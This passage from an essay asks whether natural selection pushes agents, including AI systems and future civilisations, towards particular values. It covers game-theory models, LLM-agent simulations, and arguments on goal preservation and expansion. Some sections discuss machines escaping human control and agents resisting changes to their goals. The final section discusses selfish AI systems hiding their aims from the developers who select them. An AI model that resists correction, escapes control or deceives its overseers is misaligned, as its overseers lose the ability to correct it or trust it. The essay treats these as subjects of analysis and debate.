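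The neighbours' game partly supports Waser. A far-sighted agent among tit-for-tat players sees that 20 is better than 3 and cooperates, while a short-sighted one may take the 3. But a far-sighted agent among constant defectors sees that 0 is better than −1 and defects too. More foresight wouldn't lead the tenant to refuse his lord either. So intelligence can help agents find the best response to the society they live in without leading them to a better one.

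Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher, accepts a restricted version of Waser's claim in *Ethics as an Attractor* (2008). He defines an ethics as a code that agents could do without and that leads them to benefit others in ways they otherwise wouldn't. He thinks having such a code may be an attractor in societies whose members have roughly equal capabilities, meaning that a society that almost has an ethics will come to have one. He allows that there may be other attractors with very different properties.

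Where capabilities are very unequal, Goertzel suggests a different attractor, in which the strong and the weak each treat their own group ethically but the strong exploit the weak. In human societies the oppressed can revolt because, outside the social system, they are about as capable as their oppressors, but a permanently weaker class could not revolt.

In a comment on Goertzel's post, Waser replied that slavery ended because it was less economically viable than cooperation, not because slaves revolted. Goertzel answered that slaves were never much less capable than their owners, so slavery doesn't test his claim. That seems right. Waser's history is also too simple, since the enslaved people of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, did free themselves by revolt. And even if economics eventually ended slavery, it took thousands of years.

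The philosophical dispute is about what happens when nobody can punish the strong. Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman raised this objection to Waser. Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, summarises a talk in which Fox argued that self-interested benevolence depends on other people's ability to monitor, punish and reward. An agent might also be benevolent because it has a lasting disposition to be, or because it values human welfare for its own sake. Fox and Shulman (2010) argue in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* that, without deliberate design, these routes are insufficient or unlikely in highly intelligent AI systems. Waser responds that many diverse agents will always do better in the end than a single immense one, so sociability will eventually benefit even an agent that nobody can threaten. He acknowledges that this is far from a consensus, and that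 an agent could be sociopathic for long enough to be a problem.

A variation on the neighbours' game shows where unequal power matters. Each round, a strong party can spend 1 unit to give a weak party 3, and the chance of another round is again 0.9. The table lists the strong party's total earnings.

| What the weak party has to offer | If both help | Strong party's best alternative |
|---|---|---|
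| Nothing | −10 | 0, by ignoring the weak party |
| 2 units a round, which it can withhold | 10 | 2, by accepting help once and giving none |
| 2 units a round, which the strong party can extort at a cost of 0.5 | 10 | 15, by extorting it every round |

In the top row, the weak party can't influence the strong party by playing tit-for-tat, because the strong party loses nothing when the weak party withdraws its help. A longer relationship only means giving up more to help. In the middle row, the strong party does best to cooperate, however much stronger it is. In the bottom row, both parties could gain from cooperating, but the strong party gains more by using force.

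Cooperation requires that each side gains enough from the other's help and can't get it more easily without giving anything back. Equal power isn't quite the same condition. Two equally powerful agents who have nothing to offer each other are both in the top row, while a very unequal pair can be in the middle one. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* notes that mutualism, a relationship in which each group or species provides something of value to the other, often occurs between groups that pose no threat to each other. Goertzel's condition is still a useful rule of thumb, since equals usually have something to trade and are hard to coerce.

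### Moral evolution with language-model agents

In the games so far, each type follows a fixed rule. Researchers have recently built simulations in which a large language model decides what each character does, so that characters can talk, remember, form opinions of one another and get them wrong. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution*, put eight such agents in a simulated band of hunter-gatherers. The agents could gather plants, hunt alone or together, share food, send messages, rob, fight and reproduce. Instructions assigned two agents to each of four moral types:

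- universal agents help anyone and harm nobody, even when others exploit them
- reciprocal agents help those who treat others well in return
- kin-focused agents help only their relatives
- selfish agents help nobody, and have offspring but don't care for them.

Children always inherited their parents' type. The baseline had plentiful food, two rounds of conversation before each action, and labels that showed everyone's type. In the other conditions, the experimenters made food scarce, cut conversation to one round, or hid the labels. They counted a type as surviving if any of its members were alive after 80 steps, so more than one type could survive in the same run.

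| Condition | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less conversation | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

When food was plentiful, kin-focused agents benefited from the generosity of universal agents and used the surplus for their own children. Once a family was large enough, it could support itself. When food was scarce, reciprocal agents hunted together and kept free-riders out, while selfish agents attacked each other as rivals. When agents talked less, kin-focused agents rarely got the firm commitments they wanted before joining a hunt, so they missed out on big prey.

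Zhou and colleagues attribute much of this to the time it takes to learn whom to trust and the risk of shutting out an ally by mistake. With the labels hidden, reciprocal agents sometimes took cooperators for selfish agents and refused to work with them. Universal agents didn't need to judge anyone, and nothing they did looked hostile, so they quickly earned good reputations. In another version of the paper, *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), the team goes further and argues that universal agents lead whenever judging others is slow or risky, including when conversation is limited. Their counts don't support this, since with less conversation reciprocal agents survived in three runs and universal agents in two.

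The runs are too few to support strong conclusions, and some of the differences amount to a single run. The team concludes that universal and reciprocal morality are the most stable, but in the baseline reciprocal agents survived no more often than selfish ones. Across all 20 runs, universal agents survived in 12, reciprocal agents in 10, kin-focused agents in 8 and selfish agents in 4. This is reasonable evidence that pure selfishness does badly in this setting, but weak evidence about the order of the other three. When the team repeated the baseline with two other language models, kin-focused agents again came out ahead, in seven of eight runs with one model and five with the other.

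The success of universal agents also seems to conflict with the neighbours' game, in which unconditional helpers are easily exploited. The simulation's lack of mutation may partly explain the difference. Once the selfish agents are dead, no new ones appear, so the universal agents never face the greatest threat to them, a lone defector born into a community that helps everybody.

### Values a community can't do without

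In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked which values a community needs to survive. They simulated 25 residents, each run by the language model GPT-4o, who worked in three shared factories and died if they ran out of resources. Residents could look for better work, raise children, give gifts, exchange messages and attack each other. The researchers used instructions to strengthen or remove the residents' values, one at a time, using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's standard list of ten.

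Without benevolence or security, the population quickly collapsed. Strengthening the value of either power or stimulation (the pursuit of novelty and excitement) kept the population low. Some values, such as conformity, made almost no difference. Removing tradition led to a brief population boom, which then settled down.

The team also estimated the thriving community's basin of attraction, measured as the distance between its stable population and the tipping point below which it tends to collapse. With no value altered, the gap was 19.0 residents. Without benevolence it shrank to 5.4, so losing six people could start a collapse, whereas the unaltered community would have recovered. Without tradition the gap widened to 21.4. Removing power narrowed it to 11.2, which is odd because strengthening power was also harmful. Perhaps communities need a moderate amount of ambition, or perhaps the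 instructions changed more than the intended value. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee that altering one value leaves the others unchanged.

The effects also depended on how many residents had the altered value. The community's prospects changed abruptly when about a quarter of residents lacked benevolence, and when about three quarters had a strengthened desire for power.

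These results bear on competition between communities, where a benevolent one would outlast a callous one. They do not show that selection favours benevolence within a community, because every resident in the main experiments had the same altered value, so no values were competing there. In a mixed community, a callous resident might still do better than her benevolent neighbours, as defectors did in both villages, even while she helps to bring the community down.

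Both simulations can show that an outcome is possible under stated conditions, and which change to those conditions alters it. They can also suggest mechanisms that simpler models leave out, such as the effort of judging others. They can't supply independent evidence about how morality evolved, because language models learn from text written by people who already have views about how selfish characters behave and what becomes of them. When selfish agents in the simulation turn on each other, they may be reproducing a familiar story. An evaluator model could usually identify an agent's assigned type from its behaviour, which confirms that the agents followed their instructions, but not that real hunter-gatherers with those values would act the same way.

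The designers' choices also affect which values succeed. Zhang and colleagues note that scarce resources make cooperative values more necessary in their community than they might be in a richer one or one with strong institutions. They also note that the exact tipping points vary with the language model. Zhou and colleagues left out markets, governments and competition for mates. Courts, for instance, could make it much easier to find out whom to trust, which might remove the advantage that universal agents had when nobody could see anyone's type.

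## Does selection favour survival and expansion above everything else?

Selection favours cooperation in the neighbours' game because cooperators get more help, but it would also favour robbery wherever robbers did better. So cooperation may be only a means to survival and expansion. After enough selection, agents might value survival and expansion for their own sake, and be kind or fair only when it helped them survive or expand.

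### Wanting descendants for their own sake

In *On Evolved Values* (2021), the economist Robin Hanson predicts that, with enough further evolution, our descendants will know that they simply value having more descendants. Selection acts on what creatures do, so it favours brains that behave as if they had accurate beliefs and wanted many descendants. But the behaviour has to match only in the environments where selection took place. Humans have a mix of lust, pride and tenderness towards babies, which used to lead to much the same behaviour as wanting descendants would. Contraception now lets people satisfy lust without having babies. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* points out that people regularly trade off spreading their genes against other things they value.

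Hanson expects this to change because a simple, abstract goal works better in varied and changing environments. If a new technology or law broke the link between an old desire and reproduction, someone who directly wanted descendants would notice and act differently. Someone with only the old desires would carry on as before, and her lineage would adapt only after new desires had evolved through selection.

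Hanson doesn't think that governments or groups would change the outcome. If a world government rationed births, selection would favour people who were good at winning its approval. If whole communities reproduced as units, it would favour communities that valued reproducing themselves and their parts. He also warns against mistaking influence for evolutionary success. Someone who makes the colour purple more popular is still failing in evolutionary terms if the habits that led her to promote it are dying out, and purple will probably decline too once it has lost its promoters.

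Readers of Hanson's post pointed out that "more descendants" isn't quite the right measure. Because selection can favour helping kin, biologists use inclusive fitness, which also counts the extra offspring that an individual helps relatives to have. For agents that copy themselves or merge, the right measure would depend on how they reproduce. Counting agents can also give a different result from measuring the resources they hold. For example, most future agents might be small and care mainly about replicating, while a few large agents that care mainly about keeping their territory hold most of it.

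Selection can weaken the desire for descendants if the people who want them most are worse at raising them. Suppose half a population wants descendants with a strength of 10 out of 10 but is bad at raising them, while the other half wants them with a strength of 4 and is very capable. If the capable half grows to 95 per cent of the population, the average strength of the desire falls from 7 to 4.3. The trend could reverse once somebody had both the strong desire and the ability. But it might not, if people obsessed with their posterity tended to be poor parents or unpleasant to be around. It is also extremely hard to work out which actions will produce the most descendants in a thousand years, and a parent who loves her children doesn't have to try. So the prediction that selection will favour the desire for descendants above everything else seems more plausible for agents who can forecast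 much better than people can.

Hanson later partly changed his mind. In *More On Evolved Values* he compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, presenting the rest of the mind to the world. The values people declare help them make a good impression and show which coalitions they support. Different coalitions need different values to rally round, so highly evolved agents might profess a variety of ideals, and Hanson now expects these to be closer to current human values than he had thought. He still thinks such agents would know, at some level, that they just wanted long-term influence. This matters less the more closely others can watch them, because an agent under close observation can't stray far from its professed ideals without looking like a hypocrite.

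People still care about much besides survival and expansion, but Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives two reasons why the present may be a poor guide to where selection leads. Many people are now rich enough to spend resources on things that don't help them compete, but population growth could eventually bring incomes back down to subsistence. Technology has also changed too fast for any set of practices to win out before conditions changed again. Over longer periods, competition has spread ways of life that few would have chosen. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win fights with them over territory.

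### What can exist and what will last

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals could be. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. The standard example is a highly intelligent machine whose only final goal is to make paper clips.

Anthony Berglas, in *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, argues that the only final goal is to exist. An apple tree makes apples because juicy apples lead people to look after it, and a paper-clip machine makes paper clips because its owners would otherwise turn it off. Suppose several such machines escape human control, and an error makes one of them stop pursuing paper clips. It no longer uses resources to make them, so over time it displaces the others. Berglas compares giving a machine a goal to balancing a pencil on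 its point. The pencil may stay up for a long time, but once it falls it won't stand itself up again.

Berglas's argument is about which agents would last, so it doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis, which is about which agents could exist. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a restricted version of the thesis, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. He excludes goals too complex for an agent to use and goals that refer to its own intelligence, such as wanting to be less efficient. He argues that anyone who denies this version has to say there is some goal that no efficient agent could pursue, even if a human society had a million years and huge resources to build one. He says he isn't trying to show that goals and intelligence can vary freely over time. So Armstrong can be right that a brilliant paper-clip maker is possible even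 if Berglas is right that it wouldn't survive competition.

Berglas's conclusion also needs qualifying. An apple tree has no goals in the ordinary sense. Its genes exist because they were good at persisting, but that doesn't mean the tree wants to persist. As commenters on his post objected, selection also needs time and competitors. Berglas accepts that a machine with no rivals would not be under this pressure, but he expects its parts to start competing with one another. Even agents who all value survival can also value other things, as humans do.

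How quickly selection removes an extra goal depends on how much the goal slows growth. Suppose there are a million paper-clip machines for every machine that has lost the goal. If the machines without the goal grow in number by 2 per cent a year and the paper-clip machines by 1 per cent, the two groups will be equal in size after about 1,400 years. If the paper-clip machines grow by 1.98 per cent, this will take about 69,000 years. A goal that slows growth very little could therefore survive for a very long time without any protection.

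### Racing for empty space

Selection would favour a desire to expand most strongly where there was plenty of unclaimed territory. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) models a wave of colonists spreading from star to star. Each colony grows for a while and then launches ships, which he calls seeds, to found others. He assumes that colonists' values vary, that colonies can act on those values independently, that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star system, and that the wave has been spreading for a long time.

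Let N be the number of seeds that a colony launches and A the number it must launch for one to survive the journey. At the leading edge, where nearly every system is still empty, each colony founds on average

G = N / A

new colonies. If a colony launches 1,000 seeds and 1 in 500 survives, G is 2. But the colony could have launched earlier, when it could afford only 500 seeds, and still have replaced itself. Descendants of colonists who did this would pull ahead of everyone else. As long as G is above 1, somebody can exchange surplus colonies for speed in this way. At a stable leading edge G is therefore 1, and colonists there travel at the highest average speed they can sustain.

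That leaves nothing to spare. If a colony at the edge spends a tenth of its resources on concert halls and launches a tenth fewer seeds, it founds only 0.9 colonies on average. If its descendants do the same, after 50 generations they have about 0.5 per cent of the colonies they could have had. The colonies could instead wait until they had the resources for both the concert halls and the full number of seeds, but then they would fall behind.

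These results depend on Hanson's assumptions, which he says are not the only reasonable ones, and they are strongest at the edge. His model allows for large regions behind the edge with vast unused resources. He expects few colonists to stay there, and those few to hurry to catch up, but settlers who didn't care about the race might find plenty to live on.

Some writers on the far future generalise the idea into the grabby values selection thesis. Other things being equal, they expect the agents who control the most resources to be those whose values are best suited to expansion. This selection could happen within a civilisation, as people keen to expand gain more resources than their fellow citizens, and between civilisations, as the keener ones claim more territory. Unless a civilisation fixes its values early, selection within it probably has more scope, because it can act on many groups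 over many generations.

The thesis is almost trivially true, so the dispute is mostly about how strong the effect is. Selection requires many different agents competing for a long time, and people haven't yet begun to compete for other star systems. Even strong selection doesn't always make things alike, as the variety of living species shows. The usual reply is that one trait may be predictable even when the rest are not. Someone shown a photograph of a rainforest couldn't tell which animals live there, but she could safely guess that most of them put themselves and their close relatives first.

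Another argument is that expansion would favour more attractive values. A civilisation that expands for millions of years has to keep solving new problems, so it may need tolerance, respect for truth and a willingness to correct mistakes. A dogmatic society would accumulate errors and eventually fail. This is a good reason to expect successful expanders to be open-minded about engineering, but a weaker reason to expect them to be kind, since a society can become very good at engineering without caring whether others suffer.

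### Would concern for suffering survive?

Suppose two groups both want to fill space with happy lives, but only one also cares about preventing suffering. If expanding at full speed would cause some suffering along with the happiness, only that group has a reason to slow down. Other things being equal, selection therefore works against concern for suffering.

The humane group could expand first and worry about suffering later. Agents with many other aims could also imitate pure expanders this way, and it may be one of the best ways to escape selection. But some precautions against suffering can't wait. The humane group has to think about how to avoid terrible wars before it meets its rivals. If the minds that run its ships might suffer, it has to find out whether they do before it makes millions of copies of them. It also has to guard against somebody seizing its ships and using them to cause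 suffering, a risk that the carefree group can ignore. Some humane people might join the carefree group's expedition and argue for caution from within, but the more they slow it down, the more reason the others have to leave them behind.

This is a good argument about the direction of selection if caution has no compensating benefits, but it may well have some. A group that takes care to avoid wars will lose fewer ships in them, and its neighbours may be more willing to trade with it. Other values that look like handicaps can also have benefits that offset their disadvantages. Many religions, for example, require a lot of time and money from their followers, who often have large families all the same.

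However, societies may not benefit from concern for everyone who suffers. Concern for fellow citizens helps large societies to cooperate, but animals on factory farms can't offer or withhold cooperation. Industrial societies extended rights to many more people while building those farms. Selection could therefore preserve concern for possible partners and enemies while eroding concern for powerless creatures, as in the unequal version of the neighbours' game, where the weak party has nothing to offer.

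### How much does a small handicap cost?

When groups grow exponentially, any lasting disadvantage in growth rate eventually leaves a group far smaller than its faster-growing rivals. Suppose two groups start at the same size, and caution reduces one group's growth from 2 per cent a year to 1.8 per cent. If growth compounds continuously, the faster-growing group is 7.4 times as large after 1,000 years and about 22,000 times as large after 5,000.

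But compound growth can't last forever. Over 10,000 years at 2 per cent, the faster group would grow by a factor of about 10<sup>87</sup>, and the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. After growth stops, selection can continue if the groups compete for the same limited resources, but if each keeps its own resources, the gap between them stops widening.

By contrast, a civilisation that expands through space at 90 per cent of its rival's speed has about 73 per cent of its rival's volume (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), because volume is proportional to the cube of the radius. That percentage stays the same for as long as they both expand without meeting.

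If they do meet, it matters how far apart they began. Suppose that both set out at the same time, keep whatever they reach first, and can fly past each other's territory. Let d be the distance between their starting points and k the slower civilisation's speed as a fraction of the faster one's. Directly away from its rival, the slower civilisation can travel a distance of

dk / (1 − k)

before the faster ships start arriving first.

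| Distance apart at the start | Slower civilisation's speed | Distance at which it is cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 10 light years | 90% of its rival's | 90 light years |
| 10 light years | 99% | 990 light years |
| 10 light years | one part in a billion slower | 10 billion light years |
| 1 billion light years | 90% | 9 billion light years |
| 1 billion light years | 99% | 99 billion light years |

In the top row, the slower civilisation ends up with a sphere about 95 light years across, and the faster one can take everything else within reach. In the bottom row, the faster ships never cut off the slower civilisation. The universe is expanding, so ships that left today could never reach galaxies now more than about 17 billion light years away.

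This supports the view that selection is stronger within civilisations than between them. Rival groups in one civilisation start very close together, so even a tiny difference in speed could decide which of them gets nearly everything. Distant civilisations can each claim a great deal even if their speeds differ noticeably.

A cautious civilisation might also delay its expansion. Suppose it spends 10,000 years working out how to expand without causing suffering, and then travels as fast as anyone. If its nearest rival is a billion light years away, it loses at most a strip 10,000 light years deep along the border. But if the rival is 10 light years away and sets out at once at close to the speed of light, every nearby system may be taken by the time the cautious civilisation finishes deliberating. The calculation also assumes that each side can hold what it reaches first. If attackers had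 the advantage, a faster rival could take the slower civilisation's territory as well.

### Selection before the ships leave

Before a civilisation launches its ships, earlier contests will have helped determine who decides their purpose. On Earth, one species came to dominate the planet, some regions industrialised before others, and a few companies now lead in AI. If early and fast competitors also win similar contests on other planets, the decision-makers in different civilisations may be more alike than we would expect. Any social species also has to deal with free riders and find trustworthy members to run its affairs, which may push its morality towards reciprocity and honesty.

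This reasoning suggests some convergence, but a wide range of values could still survive, because many of these contests select for things that have little to do with morality. A region with good harbours may industrialise early whatever its inhabitants think about cruelty. The range would be much narrower if the contests all favoured the same values, but there is little evidence that they do.

Astronomers have also used selection to argue that spacefaring civilisations will be peaceful. Hanson quotes Michael Papagiannis, who held that only civilisations that gave up material growth would survive, so the galaxy would fill with "stable, highly ethical and spiritual civilizations". He also quotes Carl Sagan and William Newman, who thought aggressive societies would soon destroy themselves with their weapons, leaving the least aggressive to colonise the galaxy.

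Sagan and Newman's argument is more plausible, but a society peaceful enough not to destroy itself may still want to settle every empty system it can reach. Papagiannis needs the stronger claim that growth is almost always fatal, and even a few exceptions could undermine his conclusion. Suppose that 1,000 civilisations give up growth and all survive, with one star system each, while another 1,000 pursue growth and all but one destroy themselves. If the survivor settles a million systems, it has a thousand times as many as all the civilisations that gave up growth combined.

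## Can agents escape selection by choosing or protecting their values?

One civilisation might settle a million star systems because it cares only about settling more, and another because it plans to fill them with music once it has finished. Both could send the same ships at the same speed, so selection wouldn't favour either. This suggests a general objection to the claim that selection makes some values attractors. An agent with almost any values, if it plans far enough ahead, can do whatever the best competitor does and use the gains to pursue its own values later. Selection would then affect which strategies agents use, but not which values they hold.

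### Competing now and spending later

*The strategy-stealing assumption*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019), states a version of this idea. The assumption is that for any strategy AI systems that don't share human values could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size could use an analogous one. The humans would gain a similar amount of "flexible influence", which they could later use however they wanted. ("Stealing" a strategy here means copying it.) For example, a paper-clip machine and a philanthropist would both save, invest and defend what they owned, and they would look the same until one of them began using its resources for its own goal.

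Carrying a purpose may put an agent at very little disadvantage. A starship's computer would need a vast store of technical knowledge anyway, and instructions to build a happy society on arrival would add almost nothing to it. If those instructions slowed the ship by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light year behind a rival that had travelled 10 billion light years, and chance collisions with dust would make a far bigger difference.

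Concern for the long run is the one thing that selection can still favour under decoupling. Suppose that three families each earn 5 per cent a year on their wealth. One spends most of its earnings, so its wealth grows by only 2 per cent a year and is about 7 times as large after a century. The other two reinvest everything and become about 130 times as rich, although one is saving for a hospital and the other for a palace. In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano rejects a "Darwinian attractor of cutthroat competition and vanishing empathy" and expects the future to be much more altruistic than the present. Someone who wants only to enjoy her own life has less reason to save for the next millennium than someone who wants people to flourish then. But someone who wants to found a thousand-year dynasty can be just as patient as an altruist.

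Some agents also have no reason to save resources. In the talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) imagines agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, and compares them to locusts. They would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, while even an agent that wanted to make paper clips would want to keep some of it for paper clips. Agreements don't solve this problem. Two countries in an arms race each gain from a treaty that both sides keep, because both would prefer smaller arsenals, but locusts would gain nothing from a treaty to slow down, because they want speed.

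Other values rule out particular strategies. An agent that refuses to lie can't copy a plan that depends on lying, and one that has to protect fragile dependants can't take every risk its rivals take. Wei Dai, in a comment on Christiano's post, adds that people may be unable to copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. Carlsmith admits that it is slightly unfair to invent a rival with exactly the values needed to beat good agents. Such a rival has to exist before selection can favour it. But agents that find growth attractive for its own sake are already partway to having those values, and selection could take them further.

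### The cost of keeping one's values

An agent that plans to spend its gains in ten thousand years has to make sure that whoever controls those gains will still want the same things. By then it may have redesigned itself repeatedly or left everything to distant successors. Protecting its values takes effort and means passing up opportunities. For example, some people give money away while they are young because they fear losing the desire to give, and some believers avoid books that might weaken their faith. A country that founded only the colonies it was sure it could control would have founded few, and several colonies that broke away became very influential.

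Protecting their values holds some agents back more than others. An agent that wants paper clips has to check whether every successor wants them too, while an agent that is happy for any successor to flourish can skip the checks and experiment with riskier designs.

Even a small growth advantage from skipping checks compounds over generations. Suppose two lineages start at the same size, and checks keep one lineage's growth factor 0.1 per cent below the other's in every generation. After n generations, the lineage with checks is 0.999<sup>n</sup> times the size of the other. A generation here is one round of replacing or redesigning the agents, which might take 25 years for people and perhaps a week for software.

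| Generations | Careful lineage's size relative to the carefree one | Time at 25 years each | Time at a week each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 2,500 years | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 37% | 25,000 years | 19 years |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 125,000 years | 96 years |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 250,000 years | 192 years |

However, the table counts all successors, including those whose values have changed. If a lineage of paper-clip makers skipped the checks and lost 1 per cent of its members to other values in each generation, only about 1 in 23,000 would still want paper clips after 1,000 generations. Anyone who cares about paper clips should therefore run the checks. In the decay model, drift and checks both raise a value system's decay rate, so selection favours adding checks until the next one would raise the rate by more than the drift it prevents. That may well be less than the maximum possible protection.

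The tolerant agent's advantage also has a limit. Some of the successors it welcomes will be intolerant and will care very much whose values come next, so its lineage could flourish while its tolerance died out. Its advantage therefore doesn't establish that tolerance wins, but it does give a reason to expect that successors will keep differing in their values, so selection can still act on those differences.

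Much depends on whether protecting its values keeps slowing a lineage's growth. Optimists think that an advanced agent will have to work out how to build a successor that shares its values only once. After that, checking could be as routine as the error-correcting codes that keep digital copies accurate. If protecting its values initially reduced a lineage's growth by 0.1 per cent per generation, and that reduction halved every hundred generations, the lineage would never fall below about 87 per cent of its rival's size. Sceptics reply that checking gets harder as minds become more capable. An agent may easily learn to check minds simpler than its own, but each generation has to check successors more capable than itself.

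Nobody has built a long enough series of such minds to settle this. Checks probably matter most when agents are racing for unclaimed resources or inventing unfamiliar kinds of mind, since delay is then a serious disadvantage and successors are hard to predict. If so, selection against careful agents would be strongest early, before they learned to protect their values efficiently.

### Goal preservation and lock-in

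Tomasik's *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* quotes an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which an arsonist wants to alter a book-loving agent so that it will enjoy burning books. The agent would have no complaint after the change, but it has to decide using its current values, and by those values a future self that burns books is a disaster. It will go to great lengths to prevent the change. Most goals give an agent a similar reason to preserve them, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent still has it.

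Goal preservation means preventing such changes unless the agent's current goals favour them. If it succeeds completely, the result is lock-in, a state in which values no longer change.

People already try to protect their values with marriage vows and company charters. Tomasik suggests that digital minds might do better, because they could copy themselves exactly and restore earlier versions. He also compares drifting values to a golf ball rolling randomly around a course, which may eventually fall into a hole and stay there unless something knocks it out. Values could therefore become locked in eventually, even if this is unlikely in any given century.

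Protecting values is difficult for several reasons. A society, or even a single brain, may have no one part that holds its goals, because many competing parts together determine what it does. Software is also easier to edit than a brain, so without strong protection, advanced AI might speed up drift. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI researcher whom Tomasik quotes, points out that small risks accumulate when a mind keeps modifying itself. If each change has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals, the mind has a 37 per cent chance of keeping them intact through a million changes and practically no chance through a billion. Yudkowsky concludes that such a mind must prove each change correct. Tomasik doubts that this is feasible for minds whose learning is messy and hard to interpret.

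Tomasik leans towards thinking goal preservation is hard. Even if it eventually happens, he expects values to drift so much beforehand that the final ones may seem almost completely alien to people now. It would be surprising if, of all the creatures that have lived over billions of years, twenty-first-century humans were the ones whose values lasted. This is a reasonable starting presumption, though it would be weaker if people now were unusually close to building minds that can preserve goals.

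Perfectly protecting each agent's values from change wouldn't end selection either. It would stop new value systems from appearing, but in the switching model it would also reduce switching to zero, which strengthens selection among the existing ones. In a passage Tomasik quotes, Hanson similarly expects the values of well-protected AI systems to keep drifting as a group, because some systems will gain influence and others will lose it.

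Shares of wealth can also change without selection. Christiano once suggested that if machines faithfully served their owners' values, someone with 1 per cent of the world's wealth could expect to keep 1 per cent as the economy grew. Tomasik replies that some people will invest in Google and others in Pets.com, a company that failed. Christiano accepts that his argument concerns only the expected share, and that actual shares could vary a lot.

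### A power with no rivals

Selection needs competitors, so a single power that nobody could challenge could keep values that would have lost in open competition. In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson writes that the only way out he sees is to "stop evolution". Such a power would hold whatever values it had when it won, which might be due partly to earlier selection and partly to luck. The population might then never reach the attractor that competition would have led it to.

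The victor's own parts might start competing with one another, as Berglas expected of a machine with no rivals. Ministries compete for budgets, and factions compete for recruits. If the ministries that most want to expand keep growing, the government's values will change even without an external rival. But a government that suppressed all internal competition might lose the ability to notice and correct its mistakes. Distance is another difficulty, because a government could hardly call back colonists who had left at close to the speed of light.

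Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require substantial constraints on competition, at least from locust-like agents. These might include a ban on creating such agents, or limits on reproduction and military power. He finds this frightening because a power able to enforce those rules could become a tyranny, or could end learning and experiment. The case for constraints therefore depends on how bad unrestrained competition would be, and on whether the power that emerged would resemble the one its supporters intended.

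### Change that agents approve of

Agents don't always want to keep their values. A meat-eater may wish that she cared more about animals. *Values Form a Shifting Landscape (and why you might care)* offers a simple model of such cases, in which every value system gives a score to every other value system and to itself. Let f(v, w) be how desirable w looks to someone who holds v. In the simplest version, she moves from v to a nearby w whenever

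f(v, w) > f(v, v).

Once a person has moved from values v to values w, she judges everything by w, so the scores change and the landscape shifts. If she then finds that v scores higher than w when judged by w, or f(w, v) > f(w, w), she regrets the change and would like to go back. A person can also drift a long way through small changes that each seem neutral to her at the time.

A stable point is a value system from which every small change looks like a loss to someone who holds it. Some stable points are also attractors, which means that people who start with different values move towards them. Suppose we measure concern for animals from 0 to 10, and everyone wants to move halfway from their current level to 8. Someone who starts at 0 moves to 4, then 6, then 7. Someone who starts at 10 moves to 9, then 8.5. Everyone approaches 8, even though the rule doesn't involve survival or having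 children.

This is an alternative to the attractors that selection produces, but the two processes can operate together. Approval determines which values people move towards, and selection determines how quickly the groups holding those values grow. Suppose that one person in a thousand belongs to a sect that never reconsiders its values and grows 1 per cent faster per generation than everyone else. After about 700 generations, the sect makes up half the population. As in the switching model, it might never get that far if its children reflected and left as readily as other people change their minds.

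Selection may also have shaped what people approve of. In that case, past selection could indirectly explain part of why a stable point exists, even if people who hold its values now leave no more descendants than anyone else.

Approval after a change in values is a weak test of whether the change was good. Brainwashing can produce people who are delighted with their new values, and the post acknowledges that its model can't explain how brainwashing differs from the abolition of slavery. Someone choosing her future values might look for the stable point that seems best by her present values, or for the one whose holders would rate it most highly. A fanatic's values might do very well by the second standard even if she now finds them terrible.

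### Selection directed by people

An agent can also direct the selection of others. In 2023 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection will tend to make AI systems selfish and eager to dominate. Boudry and Friederich explain in *The Selfish Machine* that he starts from Lewontin's conditions: there are many AI systems, they differ in how well they do, and developers copy features of the successful ones. Competition pushes companies and governments to hand more decisions to the most effective systems, and Hendrycks expects these systems to be deceptive and only weakly bound by morality. He thinks kinship and reciprocity, which can favour helping among animals, are unlikely to do so among AI systems that surpass humans in every way.

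Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding satisfies Lewontin's conditions too. Breeders killed dogs that attacked people, or stopped them from mating, and many breeds became gentle. Hendrycks's conclusion depends on blind selection, in which no intelligent agent chooses what reproduces. As long as people choose which AI systems get reproduced, those systems are domesticated, and selection favours whatever those people want.

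That doesn't make domesticated systems safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing. Companies might also neglect safety to beat their rivals. But Boudry and Friederich point out that competition has sometimes made dangerous technologies safer. Flying, for example, became much safer because regulators set standards and passengers avoided airlines with bad records. They accept that AI will be harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has so many uses and engineers understand it less well.

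Breeding works only if breeders can detect the traits they don't want. Suppose selfish systems would otherwise spread 5 per cent faster than docile ones each generation. If developers find and scrap 10 per cent of the selfish systems each generation, the selfish systems decline by about 5.5 per cent relative to the docile ones. If developers find and scrap only 2 per cent, the selfish systems gain by about 3 per cent.

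Unlike a dog being bred, a capable AI system might work out what its developers are selecting for and hide its aims. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system must already be selfish before it has a selfish reason to hide anything, so deception doesn't explain how selfishness evolves. For selection to produce selfishness gradually, each generation would have to become a little more selfish without developers responding effectively, and Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect this. They seem right about how selfishness originates, but if a few selfish systems arose by accident and could hide their aims, selection might still spread them.

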